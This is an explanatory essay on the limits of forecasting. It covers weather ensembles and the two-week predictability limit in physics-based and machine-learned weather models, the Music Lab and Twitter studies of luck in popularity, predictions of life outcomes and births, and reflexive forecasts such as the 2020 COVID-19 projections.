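Forecasters know roughly how large their initial errors are, so they can estimate how those errors will affect the forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) recalculates the state of the atmosphere 50 times, each time altering its observations and its model slightly, within their likely errors. A forecaster can then run a forecast from each version, producing a set of runs called an ensemble. If 35 of the 50 runs predict rain in a town on Friday, the raw forecast is a 70% chance of rain. The spread of the ensemble also shows how confident to be,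 since the runs may stay similar for a week in one weather pattern and diverge within three days in another.

The average of the runs is usually more accurate than a single run. Suppose the real weather and the n runs behave like independent draws from the same distribution, with variance s². One run differs from reality by an expected squared error of 2s², because both vary. The average of n runs has a variance of s²/n, so its expected squared error is s² + s²/n. With 50 runs, this is 1.02s², about half the squared error of a single run, with no better measurements. Vonich and Hakim cite work in which ensembles kept some skill for up to about 23 days.

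But if each run puts a storm in a different place, the average shows a weak, spread-out storm that resembles none of them. Someone deciding whether to close a harbour needs to know the share of runs that put a storm there, and needs that share to be well calibrated.

### Why a season is easier than a day

At long range, forecast runs spread out until they differ as much as the weather on randomly chosen days of the same season. The forecaster then knows nothing about a particular day beyond what is normal for the date. She may still know something about the average of many days, for the same reason that the share of heads in a thousand coin tosses is predictable.

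In a hypothetical city, the daily temperature varies around its normal value with a standard deviation of 4 °C. Each day's departure from normal has a correlation of 0.7 with the next day's, 0.49 with that of the day after, and so on. Because the correlation fades, a 90-day average varies about as much as the average of 16 independent days, with a standard deviation of about 1 °C. If a warm patch of ocean, which may last for months, raises the expected temperature of every day by 1 °C, a given day has a 60% chance of being warmer than normal, while the 90-day average has an 84% chance.

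Two recent machine-learning projects use these slow influences. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) describes a model that forecasts two weeks to two months ahead and was trained to predict only the slowly varying components, a form of coarse-graining. The model was about as skilful as ECMWF's ensemble overall, and better on several measures in weeks five and six. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a model trained on more than 10,000 years of simulated climate, because the observational record covers only a few decades. This model makes a long-range forecast in one step instead of hundreds, and its skill also came close to that of ECMWF's system.

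Over decades, even the chance differences between seasons average out. Climate is the long-run distribution of weather, and it depends much more on factors like sunlight, oceans and greenhouse gases than on the weather of the starting day. Similarly, nobody can use Lorenz's equations to predict which way the fluid will be turning at a distant moment, but we can predict that over a long run it will turn each way half the time, because the equations stay the same if x and y both change sign.

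But averaging does not remove a model's own errors. If a model makes every day 2 °C too warm, its thirty-year average will also be 2 °C too warm. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine machine-learned weather models for a simulated year each. Some runs became unstable, some drifted away from realistic conditions, and some stopped reproducing the seasons. A model can therefore forecast the next few days well and still fail to simulate a realistic year.

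### Testing the two-week limit

Researchers cannot rerun the real atmosphere from a slightly different starting state, so they use models to test how far ahead weather can be predicted. They start two runs of the same model from almost identical states and measure how long the runs stay similar. Vonich and Hakim summarise several such studies. In models detailed enough to simulate large storm clouds directly, differences stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Another study estimated that cutting today's initial errors to a tenth would extend skilful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days.

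Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, and GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, are machine-learned models that forecast the weather without solving physical equations. They are trained on about forty years of reconstructed weather to predict how the atmosphere changes over a few hours or a day, and they make longer forecasts by repeating that step. Their forecasts match or beat those of the best physics-based models on many measures.

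In 2023 Selz and Craig compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a German physics-based model. They ran each model from five slightly different estimates of the atmosphere on 26 June 2021, with differences a thousandth the size of today's uncertainty about initial conditions. The differences grew extremely fast at first in ICON but slowly from the start in Pangu-Weather. After three days, the variance in high-altitude winds among the Pangu-Weather runs was about 100,000 times smaller than among the ICON runs. If small errors in the real atmosphere grew as they do in Pangu-Weather, forecasters could predict the weather ever further ahead by measuring initial conditions more accurately.

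Selz and Craig repeated the test in 2026 with six machine-learned models. They also ran the weather model ICON on a 20-km grid for 45 days, using ten different sizes of initial error. They defined the forecast horizon as the time until the variance among runs reached a quarter of its final level. As the initial error shrank, ICON's horizon lengthened steadily until the error was about a tenth of today's, then levelled off at 12–13 days. A higher variance threshold would give a longer horizon.

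None of the six models reproduced this behaviour in a physically consistent way. Some, including Pangu-Weather, showed no limit. Others, including GraphCast, showed faster early growth and a horizon that levelled off at around 15 to 17 days, but numerical noise caused this, not storms. In two of the models, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig used an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. They suspect the models failed because of their training data. Its estimates of the atmosphere's state contain errors about a thousand times larger than the differences Selz and Craig were testing, so a model can hardly learn from it how tiny differences grow.

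Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the problem to missing detail in the data. They used a toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow, large-scale variables and 256 fast, small-scale ones, and trained 12 networks of the same design on data from it that varied in completeness. The networks trained on complete data reproduced the fast error growth, but their forecasts of the large-scale variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the large-scale variables at long intervals. This is probably because a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small features without also learning the rapid errors they cause.

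The same trade-off appeared when Pangu-Weather ran in one-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps. Small differences grew much faster, and its forecasts stayed useful for 2.0 days instead of 9.3. This is weaker evidence than the toy atmosphere, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can make an error in each. It also produced small-scale variation that its training data barely contain. All these models are still chaotic, but most lack the extra acceleration of error growth at small scales on which Lorenz's 1969 limit depends.

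### Forecasts fitted to the future

Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors may have little effect on large-scale weather, in which case the missing acceleration would not be a defect. To test this, they looked for starting states from which GraphCast's forecasts would stay close to the real weather for much longer than two weeks.

They began with the best reconstruction of the atmosphere at a past date, ran a two-day forecast and compared it with what had actually happened. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how each number in the starting state affected the forecast error. They then adjusted the whole state x by

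new x = x − η × ∂L/∂x

where L is the forecast error and η sets the size of the adjustment. After up to 100 adjustments, they extended the forecast by three days and continued.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, fitting each forecast to the following 14 days. At day ten, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less squared error than the originals on average, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the dates, they fitted the forecasts to 32 days instead. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual 0.6 standard, and some skill was statistically detectable until day 33.

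A real forecaster could not do the same, because the method needs the next month's weather as an input, and Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find such starting states in real time. There is no obvious way to reuse the corrections either. When they added the average correction to every starting state, the error fell by only 1–2%, so nearly all the gain came from adjustments specific to one date. For temperature and wind, the similarity between successive corrections faded within a day or so.

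It is harder to judge whether the experiment reveals something about the atmosphere, because an adjusted starting state might be closer to the truth or might contain an error that happens to cancel one of GraphCast's. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the error at day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the correction therefore carried over to a different model, but most did not, perhaps partly because Pangu-Weather could not use all the adjusted information.

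Vonich and Hakim's own follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens the case further. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day period. On 36 dates this cut the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. The size of the improvement therefore cannot show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. When they allowed only changes to the starting state that also helped Pangu-Weather, GraphCast's error fell by 31% instead of 79% on a related measure. They now write that the work makes their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result less certain, and ask where meaningful fitting ends and overfitting begins.

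Another reply, *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), takes the result to mean that the two-week limit applies to the full state of the atmosphere and not to its most predictable patterns, but notes that the experiment has been run only with GraphCast. Selz and Craig mention Vonich and Hakim's view as an alternative to their own, but consider physics-based models more reliable on this question.

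In a chaotic model, a small change to the starting conditions can greatly alter the forecast by the third week. The fitting procedure may therefore have adjusted those conditions so that GraphCast reproduced the effects of storms that had not yet formed on the starting date and that no measurement made that day could have revealed. If so, good 30-day hindcasts could exist even if Lorenz was right. Two weeks remains a sensible working limit for forecasts of individual days, though the evidence that the atmosphere itself imposes this limit still comes mostly from simulations.

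### Weather ignores the forecast

Weather forecasters have a great advantage because their forecasts don't affect the weather. When AEMET forecast cloud over eastern Spain before the eclipse, people could drive somewhere else, but the clouds stayed the same. Forecasters can therefore compare their forecasts with what happens and correct their methods. If it rains on only 60% of the days to which an agency gave a 70% chance, the agency can lower its figures without changing how often it rains.

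The nearest thing to an exception is a climate forecast, which may lead people to burn less coal and so help prevent the warming it describes. Even then, the atmosphere responds to people's emissions, not to the forecast itself.

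## Hit songs and retweets

People often choose a song or film partly because others have chosen it, so an early lead attracts more customers, who extend it. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. It is the same amplifying feedback as in the urn of red and blue balls, and it can make success hard to predict even with plenty of data about the product and its audience.

In a real market each song comes out only once, so nobody can check whether a hit would become a hit again. Three researchers at Columbia University solved this problem by running several copies of the same market.

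### Eight copies of one market

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. A visitor clicked on a song, listened, gave it one to five stars and could then download it free.

The site sent a random fifth of the visitors to a version that showed only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the others at random among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads, and each world had about 700 visitors.

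The researchers ran the experiment twice, with different visitors. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

Salganik and colleagues took a song's share of downloads in the version without counts as its quality, meaning its appeal to this audience when people choose independently. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. For market shares m, this is

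G = (average of |mᵢ − mⱼ| over all pairs of songs) / (2 × average share)

The measure of inequality is 0 if all songs have equal shares of downloads and close to 1 if one song has them all. A song's unpredictability is the difference in its share between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds. For example, a song with 2%, 5% and 8% of downloads in three worlds would have differences of 3, 3 and 6 percentage points, so its unpredictability would be 4 points. The overall unpredictability is the average for the 48 songs.

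Some of this difference is sampling noise. In the first experiment, an average world had about 830 downloads, or 17 per song, so shares would vary somewhat even if nobody looked at the counts. To estimate this noise, the researchers split the visitors who had seen no counts into two random halves of about 700, compared the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times.

In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the market without counts, and a song's share differed more between worlds than between the random halves. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A forecaster could therefore have predicted that showing the counts would produce bigger hits, but could not have reliably predicted which songs they would be.

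The first experiment better isolates the effect of the counts. In the second, the popular songs were also at the top of the list, where people might click on them regardless of their counts. The second audience was also 74% female, compared with 36% in the first, although the researchers doubt that this had much effect.

They conclude that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove this unpredictability. That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment showed, because different people visited each world. Someone who knew every visitor's taste and the order of arrival might have predicted more, but no record company has that information.

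In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters inverted the popularity shown for the songs, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. A forecast that a song will be a hit might likewise make it one if enough listeners believed it.

### Two songs in an urn

An urn model shows how much cumulative advantage can do by itself. Suppose two songs, A and B, are equally good, and the urn starts with one ball for each. Each new listener draws a ball at random, downloads that song, and puts the ball back with another of the same kind.

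| First two downloads | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, then A | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| One of each | 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3 |
| B, then B | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |

So after two downloads, A is equally likely to have none, one or both of them. After 100 downloads, every total for A from 0 to 100 has the same probability, 1/101, so the chance that A has between 45 and 55 of them is about 11%. If each listener chose by tossing a fair coin instead, that chance would be 73%.

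Now suppose A is the better song and starts with two balls, while B still starts with one. On average A ends up with two thirds of the downloads, but B finishes ahead in a quarter of long runs.

The shares also settle, because after 100 downloads, another one changes A's share by less than a percentage point. Someone who saw only the final chart, with A at a steady 80%, would probably conclude that A was a much better song.

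Real listeners are less easily influenced. Visitors to Music Lab heard a song before deciding whether to download it, which may be why the best songs rarely failed there.

### Luck as unexplained variance

Few researchers can run a market eight times. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, define luck in a way that also applies to ordinary data. Let S be an item's success and Q its quality, which here includes every stable feature that affects success. Luck is the share of the variance in success that is left among items of the same quality:

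F = E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S)

To see how this relates to forecasting, compare two forecasters. One knows nothing about an item and predicts the overall average, so her expected squared error is Var(S). The other knows the item's quality and predicts f(Q), the average success of items with that quality. Her expected squared error is E[(S − f(Q))²], which is the average variance among items of equal quality, E[Var(S | Q)]. The explained share of variance, written R², is one minus the second error divided by the first:

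R² = 1 − E[(S − f(Q))²] / Var(S) = 1 − F

So luck equals 1 − R². If quality settles everything, R² is 1. If quality makes no difference, it is 0.

For example, suppose two good songs sell 10,000 and 30,000 copies, and two poor ones sell none and 20,000. Measured in thousands of copies, mean sales are 15 and the variance is 125. The good songs average 20 and the poor ones 10, and every song is 10 away from its group's average, so the remaining variance is 100. F is then 0.8 and R² is 0.2. Knowing which songs are good only reduces the typical error from 11,200 copies to 10,000.

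The equation holds only for a forecaster who knows f and each item's exact quality. With a real model, 1 − R² reflects both luck and what the forecaster doesn't know, which is why Yan and Rahal object to calling anything unpredictable based on today's data. R² also depends on how much the items differ. If forecasts are off by 1,000 copies, R² is high for songs whose sales range from zero to a million, but low for songs that all sell about 5,000.

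### 852 million tweets

Martin and colleagues then tried to predict how often people would retweet a link on Twitter. They collected tweets from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular English-language sites, and counted retweets until the end of March. After removing likely spam, they had 852 million tweets from about 51 million users.

Fewer than 3% of these tweets got retweets from ten or more users. Someone who always predicts "fewer than ten" is right more than 97% of the time without knowing anything about the tweet, so Martin and colleagues predicted the number of retweets instead. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last.

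| Information given to the model | R² |
|---|---|
| The link's site and subject, the time of the tweet, a spam score and the topic | almost 0 |
| The same, plus how often people had retweeted the link before | below 0.05 |
| The author's followers, accounts followed, number of tweets and account age | almost 0.2 |
| The author's details, plus average retweets for the author's last 200 tweets | 0.42 |

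The last figure rose to 0.48 on a restricted set of 183 million tweets for which every feature was available. Adding the content features to the author's record hardly improved the predictions, and the author's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the features together.

Martin and colleagues infer that much of the remaining variance comes from randomness in how tweets spread. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because the features that failed to help mostly described the same tweets and authors in more detail. None of them recorded, for instance, which well-connected followers were online when the tweet appeared. Martin and colleagues accept that new features or methods might do better, and their own R² was already higher than the 0.34 in an earlier Twitter study by Bakshy and others.

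In that earlier study, the predictions explained a third of the variance for individual tweets, but the average predicted and actual numbers of retweets agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. A marketing agency that sends thousands of tweets could use such a model to forecast its total retweets much better than the retweets of any one tweet.

### Perfect knowledge of a simulated network

To find out how well anyone could predict retweets, Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million users, a few of whom had very many connections, as on Twitter. In each round, every user who had just received a "product" passed it to each neighbour with a fixed probability. The researchers defined a product's quality as R₀, the average number of new people each user passes it to. They ran every combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 values of R₀ 1,000 times, for 8 billion runs in total.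 They could then measure luck directly, as the variance among runs with the same starting user and quality.

When all products had the same quality, a forecaster who knew that quality and the starting user could reach an R² of 0.93 for values of R₀ that matched real Twitter. When quality averaged 0.2 and varied by 15% between products, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each product's quality exactly.

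It seems odd that a forecaster with perfect knowledge should do worse when there is more to know. Martin and colleagues suggest that products of higher quality spread further and also vary more. This is easy to see in a simpler model without a network, where each sharer passes the product to a random number of new people, following a Poisson distribution with mean R₀. The average total, counting the first person, is 1 + R₀ + R₀² + …, which is 1/(1 − R₀) as long as R₀ is below 1. The variance V of the total comes from how far each branch grows and from how many branches there are:

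V = R₀V + R₀/(1 − R₀)², so V = R₀/(1 − R₀)³

| R₀ | Average number reached | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 |

When R₀ is 0.2, the standard deviation is half the average, while at 0.9 it is three times the average. The table also shows that a small error in estimating quality can cause a large error in the forecast. A forecaster who puts R₀ at 0.8 when it is 0.9 expects half the true average.

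In the simulated network, Martin and colleagues tested the effect of such errors separately from that of real differences between products. With R₀ at 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in the forecaster's estimate rose from 20% to 30% of the true value. An error of 30% is therefore enough to close most of the gap between the ideal R² of 0.93 and the 0.48 obtained from real tweets. Few people could judge the appeal of an unpublished article or song to within 30%.

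The simulation is limited as evidence because its designers built in the randomness by giving every user a fixed chance of passing a product on. A real follower who ignores a tweet may have a reason, such as being asleep. The 0.93 is therefore the limit for a forecaster who knows the product and the starting user but nothing about what other users are doing that day. Martin and colleagues call their model a dramatic simplification.

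### Forecasts made before and after the start

The Twitter forecasts above use only information available before the tweet is posted. Many other studies use an item's early spread to predict how far it will go. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking" and note that it generally works much better.

The urn with two equally good songs shows why. Before the first download, nothing distinguishes the songs, so the best forecast of A's final share is 50% and its R² is zero. After n downloads, the best forecast explains n/(n + 2) of the variance in the final share, which is half after two downloads, 83% after ten and 98% after a hundred. Because the songs do not differ in quality, the forecast improves only because the forecaster has seen which one got lucky early.

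Predicting a hit before release and predicting it from early sales are different problems, because the forecaster has different information in each. A film studio can use opening-weekend revenue to decide how much more to spend on advertising, but not to decide which film to make. So a good forecast made after the opening is not evidence that anyone could have picked the hit from the script.

An author's past retweets are known before the next tweet, so they count as advance information. They may still partly reflect luck, because a tweet that happened to spread widely can bring in followers who retweet later ones. How the author got those followers makes no difference for predicting how widely the next tweet will spread, but it matters for predicting which of today's unknown users will be popular in five years, because those users have no such record yet.

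### The Fragile Families Challenge

Predictions can also be poor where people have no common chart to follow. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on a competition to predict what would happen to children and their families. The competition used data from a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents.

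The organisers gave the competitors 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, the competitors also received six outcomes at age 15, which were the child's grades and perseverance, whether the household had suffered eviction, material hardship or a layoff, and whether it had a carer in job training. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other families.

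Valid entries came from 160 teams. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even at 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average for every child. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the winners. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something closely related.

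The teams used varied methods but produced similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The teams also tended to mispredict outcomes for the same children, so combining their predictions helped little.

### From failed models to an unpredictable outcome

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out two conditions for concluding that nobody could have succeeded where 160 teams failed. First, the models must be varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best entry to come close to the best possible prediction from the available variables. Second, the failure must not be due to missing variables or to the way researchers defined and measured the outcome.

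The number of teams supports the first condition, but the data had three times as many variables as families, which makes it hard to learn which variables matter. Better methods might therefore have had little usable information.

A later study, described by Freiesleben and Zezulka, provides direct evidence against the second condition. Lundberg and others interviewed 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. One girl had done better than predicted, apparently because people outside her immediate family strongly supported her, and the survey had no data about them. In other cases the survey had recorded something too coarsely or wrongly, or an important event had happened after the last interview. Only the later events were impossible for a forecaster to know about when the child was nine.

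According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the competition is evidence that predictions of life outcomes from the data usually available will very probably be poor, especially for young and disadvantaged people, but it does not show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Some outcomes are easier to predict. One study they cite, of people in their forties, reached an R² of 0.53 for hourly wages.

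The Music Lab researchers could restart the market with the same songs and similar visitors and watch it end differently. Nobody can rerun a childhood, so the evidence about the limits of predicting life outcomes comes from the failure of models. The agreement among the 160 teams suggests that they had extracted most of the predictive information that 2017 methods could get from the survey variables, but it doesn't show how much a better survey would add.

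### Larger registers and language models

Researchers have since tried more outcomes, more people and newer methods. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same family study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, fitting up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01.

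A few outcomes were much more predictable. R² was 0.63 for whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. The child's sex and relative height at age nine alone predicted height almost as well as the best model. Averaging several survey questions into one outcome also helped a little, with a median R² of 0.06 for those outcomes and 0.02 for the rest. These results come from standard methods applied to only 2,121 families, so they do not show what a larger dataset or a different kind of model could do.

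Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, wrote out the lives of about 65,000 people in a German survey as lists of events in ordinary language and trained a language model with 24 billion parameters to continue them. The model predicted the type of the next event correctly in 61.6% of cases, against 58.2% for the best conventional model. It predicted both the type and the person's age correctly in 35.3% of cases, against 15.0%, a large improvement in timing. But the next event in a life is often easy to predict, as when the end of military service follows its start, and this success does not carry over to predicting a child's grades six years ahead.

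The most direct test of whether more data would help was a competition to predict births. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how 147 researchers predicted who in the Netherlands would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One part of the competition used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and the other used official records on about 6 million people, including their work, income, education, homes and family ties.

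The organisers scored predictions by F1, which has a maximum of 1. It combines the share of people predicted to have a child who did have one with the share of people who had a child that the model identified. The best model using the official records identified 64% of those who had a child, but only 55% of the people it picked out had one, for an F1 of 0.59. A language model and another large neural network trained on life histories each scored 0.57. Training on more than about 100,000 people hardly improved the predictions.

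The best survey model scored 0.76. Part of its lead was because births were more common in the survey sample, but even after adjustment it did no worse than the model trained on millions of people. Much of its success came from the respondents' plans. A model based only on whether and when they expected to have children scored 0.64, and most of the competitors' survey models did not beat it.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They simulated people with the ages, partners and intentions of real respondents, and randomly determined when couples conceived, whether pregnancies lasted and whether contraception failed. A model given all the other causes would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey, depending mainly on how many births result from failed contraception. So these chance events explain only part of the shortfall from a perfect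 score.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Some of what the simulation treats as chance, such as differences in fertility between people of the same age, may have causes that doctors could measure. But the simulation also assumes that everyone keeps the same partner and plans for three years. In reality, couples separate and people change their minds, and a forecaster in 2020 could not have known who would.

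## Forecasts that change what they predict

On 16 March 2020, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team (2020) projected that an uncontrolled coronavirus epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Four days later, Donaldson (2020) wrote in *Extensive social distancing required* that the paper had led Britain to reverse its policy, and on 23 March the government told people to stay at home. The team wrote that its modelling had already informed policy in Britain and other countries in the preceding weeks, so officials had begun to react before the public saw the figures.

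A forecast is reflexive if people learn of it and act on it in ways that change the outcome it describes. People are reacting to the forecaster, rather than to one another's choices as listeners did in Music Lab, so she also has to predict how the forecast itself will change what people do.

### A projection with a condition

The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19 mortality* (2020) summarises what lay behind the figure of 510,000 deaths. Each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average. Without countermeasures, the virus would reach 81% of Great Britain's population of about 65 million, and deaths would peak after about three months. The 510,000 deaths amount to about one for every hundred infections.

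Imperial College London's *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* contains conditional projections, which describe what would happen if stated conditions held. For a virus that causes 2.6 new infections per case, it projects 550,000 deaths in Britain if nobody does anything and 12,000 in the most favourable scenario. The virus is the same in both scenarios, and the tolls differ by a factor of more than 45 because people respond differently.

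Tens of thousands of people died in Britain's first wave, roughly a tenth of the projected 510,000. This gap doesn't count as a forecasting error, because the projection's condition never held. But the lower toll doesn't show that the projection was right, since the toll would also have been low if the virus had been less deadly than the team assumed. Nobody can check a warning that counts as a success whether or not the disaster comes. Critics can still check the model's assumptions one at a time, such as the share of infected people who die. They can also enter the measures the government took and compare the model's output with the recorded deaths.

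Readers often miss the condition attached to a forecast. Imperial College London's *NPIs summary* (2020), dated two weeks before the famous report, carries a note, added for publication, warning that the results describe a reasonable worst case for planning and do not forecast the most likely course of events.

Imperial modellers later estimated that the countermeasures had prevented 3.1 million deaths (Wighton, *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*). The estimate covers 11 European countries up to 4 May 2020 and includes 470,000 prevented deaths in the United Kingdom (NIHR Imperial BRC, *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, 2020). It cannot be checked against an outcome either, because nobody observed a Europe without countermeasures.

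The same modellers estimated that only 3.2% to 4.0% of the population had caught the virus by then. If that is about right, too few people were immune to explain why the epidemic slowed. With 4% immune, each case would still have led to about 2.3 others instead of 2.4. People must have been meeting each other less, though this does not show whether they did so because of the law or out of fear.

### Voluntary caution and the forecast horizon

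The Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team considered it highly likely that people would change their behaviour significantly even without government orders. The figure of 510,000 assumed that they would carry on as before, so it was not a forecast of what would happen if the government did nothing. To the extent that the estimate of 3.1 million prevented deaths also assumes unchanged behaviour, it attributes to governments the effect of precautions that people would have taken anyway.

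Voluntary caution matters more over longer forecast horizons. Most people who will die of an infection next week have already caught it, so what people do today can have little effect on next week's deaths. Deaths three months from now depend on infections that have not happened yet, which in turn depend on what people do in the meantime.

Suppose each case would lead to 2.4 others, but worried people cut their contacts by a third without being told to, which lowers the figure to 1.6. A forecaster who ignores this change expects 50% too many new infections after one round. After five rounds she expects about 80 new infections for each original one, but the true number is about 10. After ten rounds she expects about 6,300, but the true number is 110.

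Errors in an epidemic forecast grow exponentially, as they do in a weather forecast, but better measurement does not help in the same way. An epidemiologist who knew exactly who was infected today would still have to guess how frightened people will be in a month, which depends partly on what she publishes.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. He thought that any forecast with enough authority would change what businesses did, which would make the forecast wrong (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

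A forecast can also make itself right. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. If enough depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. A self-defeating forecast leads people to act in ways that make it false, as when a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear and drivers switch to it and fill it up.

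Both effects make it harder to test a theory by its predictions. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a prediction that would otherwise have been false may come true because people believe it, while one that would have been correct may fail for the same reason. For example, a bank's model might rate a borrower as risky, and the bank might then charge her so much interest that she defaults. The default looks like evidence for the model even if she would have repaid a cheaper loan.

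### How a published forecast can still come true

Morgenstern's conclusion does not follow. In 1954 Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Simon studied elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They compared a private forecast, which nobody else hears, with a public one.

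Let x be the published forecast of some share, between 0 and 1, and let R(x) be the share that results once people have reacted. The forecast is correct if R(x) = x. A value that satisfies this is called a fixed point. The argument that one exists has four steps:

1. If the forecaster publishes 0, the outcome cannot be lower than that, so R(x) − x is zero or positive.
2. If she publishes 1, the outcome cannot be higher, so R(x) − x is zero or negative.
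3. Suppose R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast changes the outcome by as little as one likes. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, R(x) − x then changes without jumping.
4. A quantity that starts at or above zero, ends at or below zero and never jumps must equal zero somewhere in between. The forecast at that point comes true.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the proof to forecasts of any number of quantities, such as the prices of different goods, provided the quantities stay within suitable bounds.

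Simon considered two ways voters might react to polls. They might move towards the candidate who is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or towards the one who is behind (an underdog effect). Suppose a candidate would win 48% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that a bandwagon effect lowers her share by 0.2 points for every point by which the forecast puts her below 50%. If a pollster publishes 48%, she gets 47.6%. If he publishes 47.5%, she loses half a point and gets 47.5%, as forecast. With an underdog effect of the same size, the correct forecast is about 48.3%.

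Researchers do not agree on which effect is more common. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note that published studies differ on how strong each effect is. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* says the answer may depend on the country and on whether voters are reacting to opinion polls or to early results in an election held over several days.

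A pollster may not need to know this. In the example, the two correct forecasts differ by only 0.8 points, while the share in a random sample of 1,000 voters has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If the reaction is this weak, sampling error matters more than reflexivity. The exception is a race where half a point decides the winner.

Continuity is an idealisation because voters come in whole numbers, so a real vote share changes in small jumps. This matters little when each jump is one voter out of millions, since some forecast will still be correct to within about the size of a jump. It matters much more when many people, or one government, act on the same threshold.

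Suppose the authorities close schools whenever the published forecast is above 5,000 cases. There will be 3,000 cases if schools close and 7,000 if they stay open. A forecast of 5,000 or less leads to 7,000 cases, and a higher forecast leads to 3,000. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong, even though the forecaster knows exactly how everyone will react.

### Correcting a forecast by its last result

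Even when a correct forecast exists, a forecaster may not find it by learning from her mistakes. Suppose that weekly cases equal 10,000 minus 0.25 times the published forecast, because people become more careful when the forecast is high. The correct forecast F must satisfy

F = 10,000 − 0.25F, so F = 10,000 / 1.25 = 8,000

If people react more strongly and the coefficient is 1.5, the correct forecast is 10,000 / 2.5 = 4,000.

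Now suppose the forecaster knows none of this and publishes last week's cases as this week's forecast:

| Week | Forecast and resulting cases, coefficient 0.25 | Forecast and resulting cases, coefficient 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 → 7,500 | 4,100 → 3,850 |
| 2 | 7,500 → 8,125 | 3,850 → 4,225 |
| 3 | 8,125 → 7,969 | 4,225 → 3,663 |
| 4 | 7,969 → 8,008 | 3,663 → 4,506 |
| 5 | 8,008 → 7,998 | 4,506 → 3,241 |

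The weak reaction multiplies her distance from the correct forecast by −0.25 each week, so although she starts 2,000 cases away, she is within ten by the fifth week. The strong reaction multiplies the distance by −1.5, so her forecasts swing further out each week even though she starts only 100 cases away. Since cases cannot fall below zero, the strong reaction eventually produces alternating weeks of 10,000 cases and none.

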